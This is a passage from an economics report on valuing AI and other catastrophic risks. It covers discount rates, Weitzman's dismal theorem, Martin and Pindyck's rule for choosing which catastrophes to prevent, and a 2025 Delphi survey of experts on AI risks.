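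But if the danger never passes, the same 20-year programme adds only 9.5 years when the risk is 1% a year, and 9.1 years when it is 2%. Humanity is more likely to survive the 20 years, but it still faces the same danger afterwards. So the paradox has some force for people who expect AI to remain dangerous indefinitely, and very little for those who expect a short dangerous period.

This kind of impatience also seems unlikely to explain much of why governments neglect extinction risks. Growiec and Prettner cite experiments in which people discount by an average of about 33% a year, and economic models that use about 5%. An increase of 0.9 percentage points adds little to either rate. They also suggest that people dismiss a danger that has never happened, which looks like a better explanation.

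An analyst can avoid the paradox by counting the extinction risk that an AI safety programme could remove as one of the programme's benefits. If the analyst leaves that risk in the discount rate as a fixed number, the calculation assumes that the programme can't reduce it.

### If AI makes people richer

AI could also raise the discount rate by speeding up growth, because losing a given sum matters less to richer people. If AI raised growth in consumption per person to 10% a year, Stern's formula would give a rate of 10.1%, and Nordhaus's would give 21.5%. A $1 trillion loss in ten years would then be worth about $382 billion today at Stern's rate and $143 billion at Nordhaus's.

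In a ranking, a high discount rate would favour projects that help poor people soon. But one high rate could apply to every project only if economic growth reached everyone. A family in Malawi whose income did not grow would value an extra dollar in ten years as much as it does today. HM Treasury warns that its rates may not suit aid projects, partly because growth differs between countries.

Fast growth doesn't necessarily make preventing a catastrophe less valuable. It raises the discount rate, but a richer world also has more to lose, and its people would pay more to stay alive. If the loss is a fixed share of consumption and η is 1, these two effects cancel exactly, leaving only ρ. With a higher η, the effect on the discount rate is larger, so faster growth does make prevention less valuable.

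Growth is also uncertain, and using its average to set the discount rate can be badly misleading. Suppose there is an even chance that AI brings growth of 10% a year for ten years or a decline of 2% a year. Average growth is 4%, so with η at 2 and ρ at zero, the Ramsey rule gives a discount rate of 8%. But an extra dollar in ten years would be worth about 15 cents today if the economy grows and $1.50 if it shrinks. The average is 82 cents, which implies a discount rate of only 2%. Most of that average comes from the case where the economy shrinks, because people would be poorer and need the extra dollar more.

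Freeman and Groom take 0.5 percentage points off the UK's rate for a similar reason. Deep recessions and other disasters are unlikely, but the chance of them makes saving more worthwhile. The risk of an AI disaster that left survivors poor would therefore lower the discount rate, while the risk of extinction raises it. An analyst who adjusts the rate for "AI risk" has to say which risk they mean.

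### The rates governments use

HM Treasury built the UK's old discount rate of 3.5% from 0.5% for pure time preference, 2% for growth with η at 1, and 1% for "catastrophic risk". Besides extinction, the Treasury also meant that 1% to cover disruption from natural disasters and the tendency of projects to pay off best when the economy is doing well. If the whole 1% were a yearly chance of extinction, humanity would have a 63% chance of dying out within a century.

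Freeman and Groom kept the 1%, but only as an allowance for how a project's benefits move with the economy. They left ρ at 0.5%, raised η to 1.25 and lowered expected growth to 1.5%. After the deduction for disasters, the formula gave 1.875%. They compared this with a survey, other countries' guidance and the yield on British government bonds, which was slightly above 2% after inflation. They settled on 2%, and adding the 1% allowance brought the rate for ordinary projects to 3%.

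So Stern's method and Nordhaus's can give similar answers, at least for safe investments in Britain in 2026. Much of the remaining gap comes from risk. Companies and shares earn more than government bonds partly because they do badly when people most need the money, whereas a programme that prevents disasters helps most at those times.

Along with the new rate, the UK government promised a review every five years. It accepted 15 of the 23 recommendations in full and five in part, according to the University of York.

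In 2023 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) lowered its central discount rate for judging regulations from 3% to 2% and dropped a 7% rate based on the return to capital, as the article *Circular A-4* (2025) explains. OMB withdrew the new guidance in February 2025 and restored the 2003 version, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, so agencies are back to 3% and 7%. OIRA, the OMB office that reviews regulations, also uses 7% to track the costs and savings of regulations under a 2025 executive order, according to its *Accounting Methods under EO 14192*.

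OMB (2026) set much lower rates, from 1.1% to 2.0% after inflation, but only for purposes such as comparing leases with purchases. Agencies can't use them to weigh the benefits of a regulation or a public investment against its costs.

The table shows what preventing a $1 trillion loss is worth today at each rate. The British rates fall after 30 years and again after 75, as the review recommended, while the others stay constant.

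| Discount rate | Loss in 10 years | Loss in 20 years | Loss in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern, 1.4% | $870 billion | $757 billion | $249 billion |
| UK review, protection against disasters, 1.5% at first | $862 billion | $742 billion | $339 billion |
| US guidance of 2023, since withdrawn, 2% | $820 billion | $673 billion | $138 billion |
| UK review, ordinary projects, 3% at first | $744 billion | $554 billion | $78 billion |
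| US lower rate, 3% | $744 billion | $554 billion | $52 billion |
| Nordhaus, 5.5% | $585 billion | $343 billion | $4.7 billion |
| US higher rate, 7% | $508 billion | $258 billion | $1.2 billion |

For a loss a century away, the review's rate for protection against disasters gives an even higher value than Stern's rate, and almost 300 times the value at the higher American rate. For a loss ten years away, it gives only 1.7 times the value at the American rate.

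The Treasury would have to agree that a project qualified for the review's lower rate. AI safety work has a good case for that rate if it prevents disasters that leave survivors much poorer. The argument doesn't directly apply to extinction, because the lower rate reflects how badly survivors would need help.

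## Weitzman's dismal theorem: cost-benefit analysis with fat tails

Stern and Nordhaus disagreed about how much a future loss should count. Martin Weitzman, a Harvard economist, thought this mattered less than the uncertainty about how bad the loss could be. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he proved that, under certain assumptions, the value of protecting the future has no upper limit if people have only limited data about how bad things could get. He called this the dismal theorem. His main example was climate change, but he listed "runaway computer systems" among a handful of other dangers that might be comparable.

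### How the theorem works

Weitzman's model has two dates, today and about two centuries from now. Consumption per person is 1 today and an unknown amount C in the future. He works out how much consumption people would give up today to guarantee one more unit in the future. This amount is the average value of C^(−η), reduced for pure time preference. If η is 2, the extra unit is worth 100 times as much to people with a tenth of today's consumption as to people today.

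Suppose first that the logarithm of C follows a bell curve with a known centre μ and a known spread s. Leaving out pure time preference, the extra unit is then worth

e^(−ημ + η²s²/2)

This is the Ramsey rule with an allowance for risk. A wider spread, meaning more uncertainty about growth, also makes the unit more valuable, but its value is still finite.

But people don't know s and have to infer it from a limited number of observations, which Weitzman compares to the findings of scientific studies. He uses Bayesian statistics, in which people start with a prior, their view of how plausible each value is before they see any data, and then revise it. In his prior, the plausibility of a spread falls as 1/s^k, where k measures how much people know at the start. After n observations, the plausibility of large spreads falls as 1/s^(n+k), so data make a very large spread less plausible but never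 rule it out.

The table shows the results for nine observations, k = 1, η = 2 and no expected growth, using the 1/s^10 rule throughout.

| Spread s | Value of a sure unit | Plausibility, compared with s = 1 | Value × plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 1 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 2,981 | 1 in 1,024 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 66 million | 1 in 59,049 | 1,112 |
| 4 | 79 trillion | 1 in 1,048,576 | 75 million |

The value of the unit grows exponentially while the plausibility shrinks only as a power of s, so their product, in the last column, eventually rises without limit. The overall value is the sum of these products over every possible s, so it is infinite. More data only delay the rise. With 99 observations, the product is tiny until s reaches about 11, and then it also rises without limit.

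Averaging many bell curves of different widths also produces a fat tail. The average looks much like a bell curve in the middle but falls only polynomially at the extremes. The theorem doesn't depend on starting with bell curves, though. Even someone who is sure that a worst case exists doesn't know how bad it is if they don't know the scale.

The infinity comes from futures in which people have far less than anyone could live on. With a spread of 4, about one outcome in six leaves them with less than 2% of today's consumption. The theorem therefore depends on how the utility function, the formula that turns consumption into welfare, behaves as consumption approaches zero.

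### A price for civilization

Weitzman did not think society should spend everything it has on preventing climate change. To get a finite answer, he set a minimum level of consumption, D, below which people die, and gave death a utility of zero. He then tied D to the value of a statistical life.

If η is 2, the utility of consuming C is 1/D − 1/C. Let λ be the value of a statistical life, measured in years of consumption. In this model λ equals 1/D − 1, so D is 1/(1 + λ). Weitzman put λ at roughly 100 for one person's life, which makes D about 1% of today's consumption. But he was pricing something more like civilization or life on Earth, for which he thought λ should presumably be much higher. If λ is 1,000, D is about 0.1% of today's consumption.

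The same model gives the share of their consumption that people would give up to remove a chance q of the catastrophe:

λq / (1 + λq)

At a chance of 0.5%, they would give up 33% of consumption if λ is 100, 83% if it is 1,000 and 98% if it is 10,000. The middle figure is Weitzman's own example. All three are finite, but nobody knows which λ is right, and a finance minister could do little with a range from a third of consumption to nearly all of it.

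Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, used a simpler calculation to estimate how much people would pay to avoid extinction from warming. Americans valued a statistical life at about $10 million, or 200 years of average income. At that rate, each person would pay about ten years' income to avoid a 1 in 20 chance of warming that kills off humanity. He said the estimate had serious flaws. It should be lower because the extinction would be centuries away, and higher, perhaps considerably, because all of humanity would die rather than one person.

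The philosopher David Frank doubts that studies of ordinary risks can settle the price of a civilization. In *Ethics of the scientist qua policy advisor* (2017), he questions whether economists may infer even the value of one life from how people behave around danger. It is also unclear whether a civilization is worth more than the sum of the lives in it.

### What the critics said

Nordhaus thought the theorem needed very special assumptions. Utility has to fall without limit as consumption approaches zero, and the tail has to be fat enough, given people's risk aversion. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) looked for such a tail in the economic history of 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. Output per person fell by at least 15% in 11% of the ten-year periods, and by more than half in about 1%. His estimates of the tail exponent, which is higher when extreme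 falls are rarer, ranged from about 2.3 to 4.5. With an exponent of 3, he calculated, risk aversion (η) would have to be at least 4 to make the result infinite, whereas Weitzman had used 2.

This is good evidence about depressions and civil wars but weak evidence about extinction, because no country in the sample lost its entire population. The tail also looked fatter among the worst slumps, with an exponent of only about 2.4 for falls of more than 70%.

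Nordhaus also criticized Weitzman's climate figures. Weitzman had assumed a 5% chance that doubling greenhouse gases would eventually warm the planet by more than 10°C, and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He derived these figures partly by averaging the upper limits from 22 studies, which Nordhaus considered a statistical mistake because it would give a study with ten observations as much weight as one with 10,000. Weitzman himself had called the figures extremely crude, and the theorem doesn't depend on them.

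A different objection is that the theorem covers only the value of the first tiny unit sent to the future. Horowitz and Lange (2014), in *Cost–benefit analysis under uncertainty*, showed that where Weitzman's measure applies, society should still spend only a finite amount on protection. The economist Larry Karp had made a similar argument. Once people have sent something that is certain to arrive, nobody in the future has zero consumption, so the next unit has only a finite value.

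Suppose there is a 1% chance that future people will have nothing and a 99% chance that they will have as much as people today. If η is 2 and we don't discount for time, the marginal value of transferring consumption to them is infinite at first, but the best total transfer is only about 13% of today's consumption. If the 1% chance were instead 0.1%, the best transfer would be about 6%.

Karp also found that the best amount depended about as much on pure time preference as on the chance of catastrophe, whereas Weitzman had suggested that the catastrophe could matter much more. Frank describes a later test by the economist Simon Dietz that gives some support to both views. Dietz allowed climate change to destroy up to 99% of consumption. The average damage from a ton of carbon dioxide was $445 with ρ at 0.1% and η at 1, and $346 with ρ at 1.5% and η at 3. Discounting still mattered, but much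 less than it had in the disagreement between Stern and Nordhaus. One reason is that a higher η gives less weight to losses in a rich future but more weight to losses in a ruined one.

Robert Pindyck of MIT thought economists were paying too much attention to whether the tail was fat. In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2010), he compared two distributions for warming, each with about a 10% chance of exceeding 4.5°C. The chance of exceeding 10°C is 0.7% in the thin-tailed distribution and 4.1% in the fat-tailed one. He assumed that 10°C of warming would destroy 91% of consumption. He then capped the value of an extra unit of consumption, so that it stopped rising beyond a certain temperature.

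The table shows the average value of an extra unit, calculated from his formulas with η = 2. A higher value justifies more spending on prevention.

| Value stops rising at | Consumption left at that point | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6°C | 14% | 11.2 | 9.0 |
| 10°C | 9% | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 15°C | 6% | 13.0 | 17.0 |
| 30°C | 3% | 13.0 | 27.6 |
| No cap | — | 13.0 | Infinite |

With a cap at 6°C, the thin tail justifies more spending than the fat one because it makes moderate warming of 2°C or 3°C more likely, and with a low cap those outcomes make up more of the total. Pindyck concluded that a fat tail is neither necessary nor sufficient for a strong climate policy. If a near-existential threat is reasonably likely and people can reduce it, they should, whatever the shape of the tail.

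The same table also supports Weitzman. With a thin tail, the answer hardly changes once the cap is above 10°C. With a fat tail, it more than doubles as the cap rises from 10°C to 30°C, and nobody knows where the cap should be. In his reply to critics, Weitzman said the real problem was that the results depend on assumptions nobody can check, and he called infinity a "side show". The critics showed that the answer can be finite, but they didn't find a reliable way to choose it.

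### Millner's verdict

Millner thought most of the objections worked only against the theorem as Weitzman stated it. Karp's argument, for example, assumes that people can send consumption to the future with certainty. But a catastrophe that ruins the economy may also wipe out people's savings.

He therefore rebuilt the theorem around a policy that makes extreme warming less likely without ruling it out. At high temperatures T, consumption falls as T^(−γ), where γ is the steepness of the damage. The probability of extreme warming falls as T^(−g), where g is the tail exponent. If η is above 1, the loss of welfare grows as T^(γ(η−1)). The expected loss is finite only if the probability falls fast enough to outweigh this growth, which requires

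g > 1 + γ(η − 1)

In Nordhaus's climate model γ is 2, and one well-known model of the climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide gives a g of 2. With these values, the loss is finite only if η is below 1.5. It is therefore finite with Stern's η of 1 but infinite with Nordhaus's η of 2, although Nordhaus doubted that the theorem applied to climate change. With Weitzman's later estimate of γ, about 6.7, η has to be below 1.15 for the loss to be finite.

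Cutting emissions might raise g by making extreme warming less likely. If g passes the threshold at some level of spending, society should spend at least that much. If it never does, the expected loss is infinite whatever society spends.

Other critics argued that the tail can't be fat because the oceans warm slowly, which limits how hot the planet can get by any given date. Millner agreed that this might rule out a fat tail for temperature, but not for consumption. The usual damage formulas leave people with something to consume at any temperature, even one too hot to survive. If consumption instead reaches zero at some temperature, and there is any chance of getting that hot, the expected loss is infinite for any η of 1 or more, even if the tail isn't fat.

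The objection to the utility function is stronger because it works for any distribution. Economists use the standard function mainly because it is convenient, and rational choice theory doesn't require it. If utility and the value of an extra unit of consumption are both bounded, every expected loss is finite. Millner suggested a function in which an extra unit is worth a large but finite amount to someone with nothing, and a parameter, ν, controls that amount. In his example, the value of a guaranteed unit changes by a factor of about 100 million as ν goes from 0.001 to 1, but hardly changes as ν rises above 1. He took this as a reason to set ν above 1.

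With that choice, and with η at 4 as in Millner's example, setting ν at 1 means an extra dollar does only 2.4 times as much good for someone with nothing as for someone with today's average consumption. Few people who have seen a famine would accept that figure. With ν at 0.1, the dollar does 150 times as much good, which is easier to believe, but then the answer again depends heavily on ν. The infinity disappears, but people still have to decide how bad a catastrophe is. Millner accepted this and thought economists had neglected the question.

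Millner also noticed that Weitzman's model ignores population size. It measures the welfare of an average person, who becomes more and more miserable as consumption falls towards zero, when in reality most people would die. Millner preferred to multiply the number of people by how far their average welfare exceeds a set level, above which an additional life makes the world better. Catastrophes then count for less than in Weitzman's model, because few people are left to live in misery. The loss is finite if the population shrinks fast enough as consumption falls. With η at 2, the population has to shrink by a greater proportion than consumption does.

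### When tiny probabilities decide everything

Nordhaus used the example of an asteroid to show what was wrong with the standard utility function. Suppose it would cost $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid that might destroy all consumption. With η above 1, the function implies that society should pay even if the chance of a collision is 1 in 10^20, or far smaller. Philosophers call this kind of result fanaticism.

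A finite loss can cause the same trouble if it is large enough. If an analyst counts 8 billion lives, a 1-in-10^20 chance of extinction means an expected loss of less than a billionth of a life. The expected loss rises to 10 billion lives if the analyst instead counts 10^30 possible future people. Anyone who describes a big enough disaster could then claim the whole budget without any evidence that the disaster is likely.

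Analysts could avoid this problem by ignoring every probability below some cutoff, such as 1 in a million, but Weitzman objected that small and uncertain probabilities are not zero. What a cutoff excludes also depends on how people describe the danger. A 1-in-1,000 risk of extinction counts in full, but if someone divides it into 2,000 equally likely causes, each has a chance of 1 in 2 million and the cutoff excludes them all.

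Limiting utility is more consistent. Millner cites a theorem by the economist Graciela Chichilnisky, which shows that with bounded utility, sufficiently improbable events can't change which of two policies is better. But the theorem doesn't give a threshold for how improbable they must be. The higher the limit on utility, the less probable an event can be and still change which policy is better.

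This objection applies to only some arguments for AI safety. Someone who thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is 5% isn't relying on a tiny probability. The invented $10 billion programme cuts the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the yearly reduction in risk that each person gets from the invented bed nets. A $1 million grant with the same return would cut it by 1 in a billion, but only because the grant is a small part of a large effort. The objection is much stronger when the danger itself is very improbable and the case for spending depends on an enormous number of future people.

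### What the theorem means for AI

Human extinction doesn't fit Weitzman's original model well. In the tail of his distribution, every outcome has a worse one that is slightly less likely. Extinction is a single outcome with a single probability, and no outcome is worse if an analyst counts deaths. The theorem is also about the value of a sure unit of consumption, which would be worthless after extinction.

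With a finite price per life, the expected loss is therefore finite. At the $240,000 a life used in the 2023 Copenhagen exercise, the deaths of all 8 billion people would be a loss of $1.9 quadrillion, and a 1% chance of that would be an expected loss of $19 trillion. At the American price of $14.2 million, the same 1% chance would be an expected loss of $1.1 quadrillion. A fat tail in the distribution of AI disasters beyond that point makes no difference, because everyone would already be dead. Counting future generations raises the loss, but it remains finite as long as the number of future people is finite.

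The standard utility function instead makes any chance of extinction an infinite expected loss, whether from AI, asteroids or engineered pandemics, if extinction means zero consumption and η is 1 or more. The loss stays infinite whether a programme cuts the AI risk from 5% to 1% or only to 4.9%, so an analyst can't use the calculation to tell a good programme from a poor one. The analyst could instead rank programmes solely by how much they reduce the chance of extinction. But then malaria nets would get no funding for the lives they save until nobody could reduce any extinction risk further. No budget-holder would accept that, so a usable ranking needs the loss from extinction to be finite.

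The table uses the formula from Weitzman's bounded model, with η = 2, to show how much of their consumption people would give up to remove the whole risk.

| Chance of extinction | If λ is 100 | If λ is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 99% |
| 1% | 50% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 50% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 9% |

These figures are not a budget for AI safety, since no available programme would remove the whole risk. A tenfold change in the probability affects them exactly as much as a tenfold change in λ. Economists have some evidence about what people will pay to avoid ordinary risks of death, but much less about the probability of an AI catastrophe.

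Weitzman judged climate change more worrying than the other dangers on his list, though he called this little more than intuition and gave reasons only for genetically modified crops and asteroids. He worried less about asteroids because astronomers know a good deal about their orbits and how often they have hit the Earth. Advanced AI has no such record, so by his standard it belongs with climate change, among the dangers about which people have few observations and little prior knowledge.

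A few years without a catastrophe should lower estimates of the risk only slightly. Suppose someone gives equal probability to two views, that AI has a 1% chance of ending humanity each year and that the chance is 0.01%. Ten safe years are 90% likely on the first view and 99.9% likely on the second, so after ten such years this person should lower the probability of the first view from 50% to 47.5%. Their average estimate of the yearly risk then falls from 0.505% to 0.48%, which reduces the expected loss by only about 5%. If AI systems become much more capable during those years, the evidence is weaker still, because the early years provide little evidence about the later systems.

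## Martin and Pindyck: why catastrophes cannot be ranked one at a time

Weitzman and his critics asked what society should pay to avoid one catastrophe, but governments face several at once. Ian Martin, an economist at the London School of Economics, and Robert Pindyck, the MIT economist who had questioned the importance of fat tails, studied this problem in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015). They showed that even if every prevention project is worth more than it costs when judged alone, society may do better by leaving some of them unfunded.

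*Averting Catastrophes* (2014), an earlier draft by Martin and Pindyck, gives the intuition with a very long list of separate dangers, each of which costs the same to prevent and passes a cost-benefit test. An analyst who judged them one at a time would approve the whole list, but paying for it would leave people with almost nothing to live on.

### Two catastrophes that halve consumption

In the 2015 paper's simplest example, two catastrophes will strike on the same future date unless society prevents them. Each would halve consumption. Preventing either one costs 35% of consumption, both today and on that date. Risk aversion (η) is 2 and there is no discounting, so welfare is −(1/consumption today + 1/consumption later).

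| Society prevents | Consumption today | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100% | 25% | −5.00 |
| One | 65% | 32.5% | −4.62 |
| Both | 42.25% | 42.25% | −4.73 |

People would give up as much as 40% of their consumption to prevent either catastrophe, so each project passes a cost-benefit test on its own if it costs 35%. But at that cost per project, preventing only one catastrophe is better than preventing both.

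Part of the reason is background risk. While the other catastrophe is still coming, people in the future will be poor, so an extra dollar will be worth a lot to them. If society removes that catastrophe, people would pay only 33% to prevent the remaining one, which is less than prevention costs.

Each large project also leaves society poorer, so the next one is harder to afford. Martin and Pindyck reduce this effect by applying the second tax only to what remains after the first, so it takes about 23% of the original consumption instead of 35%. Being poorer then raises the value of the second project as much as it raises the welfare lost by paying for it, so the result in the example depends only on background risk. If each project instead cost a fixed 35% of the original consumption, preventing both catastrophes would leave people with 30% of it and reduce welfare to −6.67, which is worse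 than doing nothing.

Background risk works this way only if η is above 1. At Stern's η of 1, losing half their consumption matters equally to rich and poor, so an analyst can judge each project alone. The same loss matters more to the poor at Nordhaus's η of 2.

### The rule for choosing a set

In the full model, each kind of catastrophe strikes at random, with a given average number of strikes per year. It can strike more than once, and each strike permanently cuts consumption by a random share. Society can eliminate one kind by paying a permanent tax on consumption, τ. The benefit, w, is the largest share of consumption people would permanently give up to be rid of it.

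Let a be the average number of strikes a year and d the average proportional increase in C^(1−η) when the catastrophe strikes, where C is consumption. If η is 2 and consumption halves, d is 1. With consumption otherwise growing at a rate g, welfare is −1/((η − 1)D), where

D = ρ + (η − 1)g − (a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …)

Eliminating a catastrophe removes its term from the bracket, which raises D by a proportion B = ad/D. The benefits of different projects therefore add up. Other catastrophes make D smaller and so make every B larger, which is the background risk again. Taxes multiply instead, because each one takes a share of what the last one left. In terms of w and τ, the benefit and cost of a project are

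B = (1 − w)^(1−η) − 1  and  K = (1 − τ)^(1−η) − 1

The best set of projects is the one with the highest score:

(1 + the sum of the Bs) / (the product of the (1 + K)s)

Doing nothing scores 1. Once society has chosen some projects, adding another raises the score only if

B/K > 1 + the sum of the Bs already chosen

A project passes an ordinary cost-benefit test if B/K is above 1, but preventing large catastrophes raises the ratio that every other project must meet. Analysts can discard any project that fails on its own, but there is no general shortcut for choosing among the rest. They have to compare every combination, which means 128 for seven projects. The rule also works only if D is positive. If the losses have too fat a tail, expected welfare is infinitely bad, as in Weitzman's theorem, and the formula gives no answer.

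Martin and Pindyck applied the rule to seven dangers. Their inputs for floods, storms and earthquakes came from a large record of disasters, but for the other four they relied on a few rough estimates and their own guesses. The table shows the benefit and cost of eliminating each danger, as a share of consumption, and whether it belongs in the best set.

| Danger | Cost | Benefit, η = 2 | Prevent? | Benefit, η = 4 | Prevent? |
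|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major pandemic | 2% | 15.9% | Yes | 30.9% | Yes |
| Climate catastrophe | 4% | 4.8% | No | 18.0% | Yes |
| Nuclear terrorism | 3% | 8.6% | Yes | 14.1% | Yes |
| Bioterrorism | 3% | 4.7% | Yes | 7.9% | No |
| Floods | 2% | 6.1% | Yes | 9.6% | Yes |
| Storms | 2% | 5.1% | Yes | 8.2% | No |
| Earthquakes | 1% | 1.1% | No | 2.0% | No |

The benefit of averting each catastrophe exceeds the cost. Yet when η is 4, protection against storms is left off the list even though it is worth four times what it costs. A higher η strengthens the case for averting the climate catastrophe, by contrast, because it gives more weight to rare, severe losses. That catastrophe strikes only once in 250 years on average but cuts consumption by about 20%. An AI catastrophe that left survivors would probably be rare and severe, so its place in such a list would also depend heavily on η.

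### An example with AI

In that exercise, the dangers society should leave alone have the lowest benefit-cost ratios, so a ranking would have worked if the analyst had known where to stop. In other cases, a ranking can fail even if the analyst knows where to stop. The next table uses invented inputs and sets η to 2. In it, an AI catastrophe means an event that kills billions but leaves survivors, with the deaths converted into an equivalent loss of consumption.

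| Danger | Benefit (w) | Cost (τ) | Ratio (w/τ) | B | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller disaster | 14% | 4% | 3.5 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Engineered pandemic | 50% | 15% | 3.3 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| AI catastrophe | 75% | 30% | 2.5 | 3.00 | 0.43 |

An analyst who works down the ranking starts by preventing the smaller disaster, which scores 1.12. Adding the pandemic raises the score to 1.76, and adding AI raises it to 2.95. Because each step raises the score, the analyst funds all three. But the score would be higher, at 2.98, if the analyst dropped the top-ranked project and prevented only the pandemic and the AI catastrophe.

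With the two larger dangers gone, people would pay only about 3.2% of consumption to prevent the smaller disaster, rather than 14%. Prevention costs 4%, and funding it anyway would be as bad as losing about 0.9% of consumption forever.

The error can also favour AI. If preventing the AI catastrophe cost 60% of consumption, it would still pass a cost-benefit test on its own, since people would pay up to 75% to avoid it. But the best set to prevent would be the pandemic and the smaller disaster, with a score of 1.76, against 1.69 for all three.

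### When catastrophes kill

The 2015 paper treats every catastrophe as a loss of consumption. *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck 2020) adds disasters that kill people but leave the survivors' consumption unchanged. Martin and Pindyck set the value of a statistical life at seven times a person's lifetime consumption, near the middle of published estimates. With η at 2, a death is then as bad as losing 87.5% of one's consumption, and a pandemic that kills 5% of the population is as bad as a 26% cut in everyone's consumption.

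Preventing pandemics like the 1918 flu would be worth about 10% of consumption if the chance of one were 2% each year. If pandemics were twice as likely and economic slumps more frequent, it would be worth 18%. More than a third of each figure comes from background risk, here the chance of a severe slump.

These estimates depend on the value assigned to a life. If each life is valued at seven times lifetime consumption, the US population is worth about $3,000 trillion, nearly four times the present value of 40 years of American output. Martin and Pindyck accept that this overstates what society would pay to save large numbers of people. At two or three times lifetime consumption, preventing pandemics is still worth 4% to 9% of consumption.

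The simple formula for choosing a set no longer works, because the model now has two groups, the living and the dead, with different levels of consumption. An analyst has to calculate welfare separately for each combination. Pindyck and Martin's 2017 draft *Averting Catastrophes that Kill* does this for a deadly virus and nuclear terrorism, each costing 5% of consumption to prevent. Usually society should prevent both. With η at 4 and a life valued at only three times lifetime consumption, it should prevent only the terrorism. If a life is worth seven times lifetime consumption but the population isn't growing, it should prevent only the virus.

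Neither model covers extinction, because some people always survive in both. Including extinction can reverse the effect of background risk. Growiec and Prettner treat the chance of extinction as a reason to discount the future, so one extinction risk makes removing another less worthwhile.

Suppose AI and engineered pandemics each have a 1% chance of ending humanity every year, and everything else combined has a 0.1% chance. Humanity can then expect to last about 48 more years. Permanently removing the AI risk adds 43 years if the pandemic risk remains, but 909 years if the pandemic risk has already been removed. Removing both adds 952 years, but an analyst who judges the two projects separately would credit each with only 43. That undervalues them because preventing one kind of extinction strengthens the case for preventing the other.

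### When projects are small

For losses that leave survivors, the problem disappears when the projects are small compared with the economy and there aren't too many of them. If every benefit and cost in the invented AI example were divided by 100, the bar for the last project would rise only from 1 to about 1.01, and society should fund all three. But if there were hundreds of dangers, and preventing each one were worth 2% of consumption and cost 1.5%, society should prevent only 17 of them when η is 2, and only six when η is 4.

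Current AI safety budgets are far below that size. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, the funder Macroscopic Ventures plans to donate $100 million in 2026, and another funder, SFF, plans to give $20 million to $40 million. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that a further $40 billion a year from the funder Coefficient Giving depends on two stock-market listings.

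Martin and Pindyck's dollar figures imply that Americans consumed roughly $14 trillion in 2018. Macroscopic's $100 million is less than a thousandth of 1% of that. The invented $10 billion AI programme would take 0.07%, and $40 billion would take 0.3%. All three amounts are smaller shares of world consumption.

Ranking projects one at a time also requires their benefits to be small. At the 2023 Copenhagen price, the invented programme's expected benefit is about $19 billion, or 0.14% of American consumption, so funding it would barely change the value of malaria nets or pandemic preparedness. A $40 billion programme that removed a danger worth half of all consumption would easily pass a cost-benefit test, but it would double the threshold for every other project.

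The same distinction applies to the American Economic Association's *Does cost-benefit analysis apply to catastrophic events?* (2015), a summary of the 2015 paper for general readers. It opens with $40 million a year for pandemic research, $500 million for an asteroid telescope and $2 billion to protect power grids. None of this spending would make Americans noticeably poorer, so the projects would affect one another's value only if they removed a large part of the danger.

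A budget-holder can therefore rank ordinary AI safety grants by their benefit-cost ratios, as long as analysts measure the benefits with the world's other dangers still present. The method becomes unreliable for policies that would reshape the economy, such as a long halt to AI development or spending at least 1% of GDP a year on AI risk. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) reports that the economist Charles Jones finds spending on that scale worthwhile. Analysts would have to compare combinations of such policies and other large programmes.

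## Expert estimates of AI risk: ranking when probabilities are disputed

To calculate a benefit-cost ratio for AI safety work, an analyst needs to know how likely an AI catastrophe is and how much the work would lower that chance. Researchers can't estimate either number from past catastrophes, so they ask experts. Expert estimates of the chance of catastrophe range from well under 1% to 25% or more. Researchers have asked much less often how much safety work would lower it.

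### What 272 experts thought in 2025

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries to compare 24 AI risks, from discrimination and fraud to AI systems that pursue their own goals. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

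Each expert rated only the risks they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Harm counted as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than 1 million people, cost more than $100 billion, or ended democracy worldwide. The experts did this once assuming that governments and organizations add no new safeguards, and once assuming that they add "pragmatic", cost-effective ones.

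The table shows the average chance of catastrophic harm for the five risks that the experts rated most severe.

| Risk | No new safeguards | Pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% | 12% |
| People using AI for weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Races to release unsafe AI | 16.6% | 7% |
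| False information | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |

The order within this group means little, because the average severity scores range only from 3.44 to 3.49 out of 5. Without new safeguards, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm. With safeguards, only five stayed above 10%, but none fell below 5%.

These figures are high partly because the threshold for a catastrophe is low. At the American value of $14.2 million a life, a loss of $100 billion equals about 7,000 deaths, whereas extinction would mean 8 billion. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but one of those tournaments used a threshold of 800 million deaths. No one can add up the 24 probabilities, because the risks overlap. For example, an AI that helps someone make a biological weapon fits at least two of them. The experts also never estimated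 the chance that at least one catastrophe happens.

After reading one another's reasons, the experts came to mostly agree that the public and users of AI were the most vulnerable, and that governments and the developers of general-purpose models should do the most about the risks. They still disagreed sharply about the chance of catastrophe, especially from dangers with no track record, such as AI systems with goals of their own. When each expert chose the three risks that worried them most, the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 27% of the lists.

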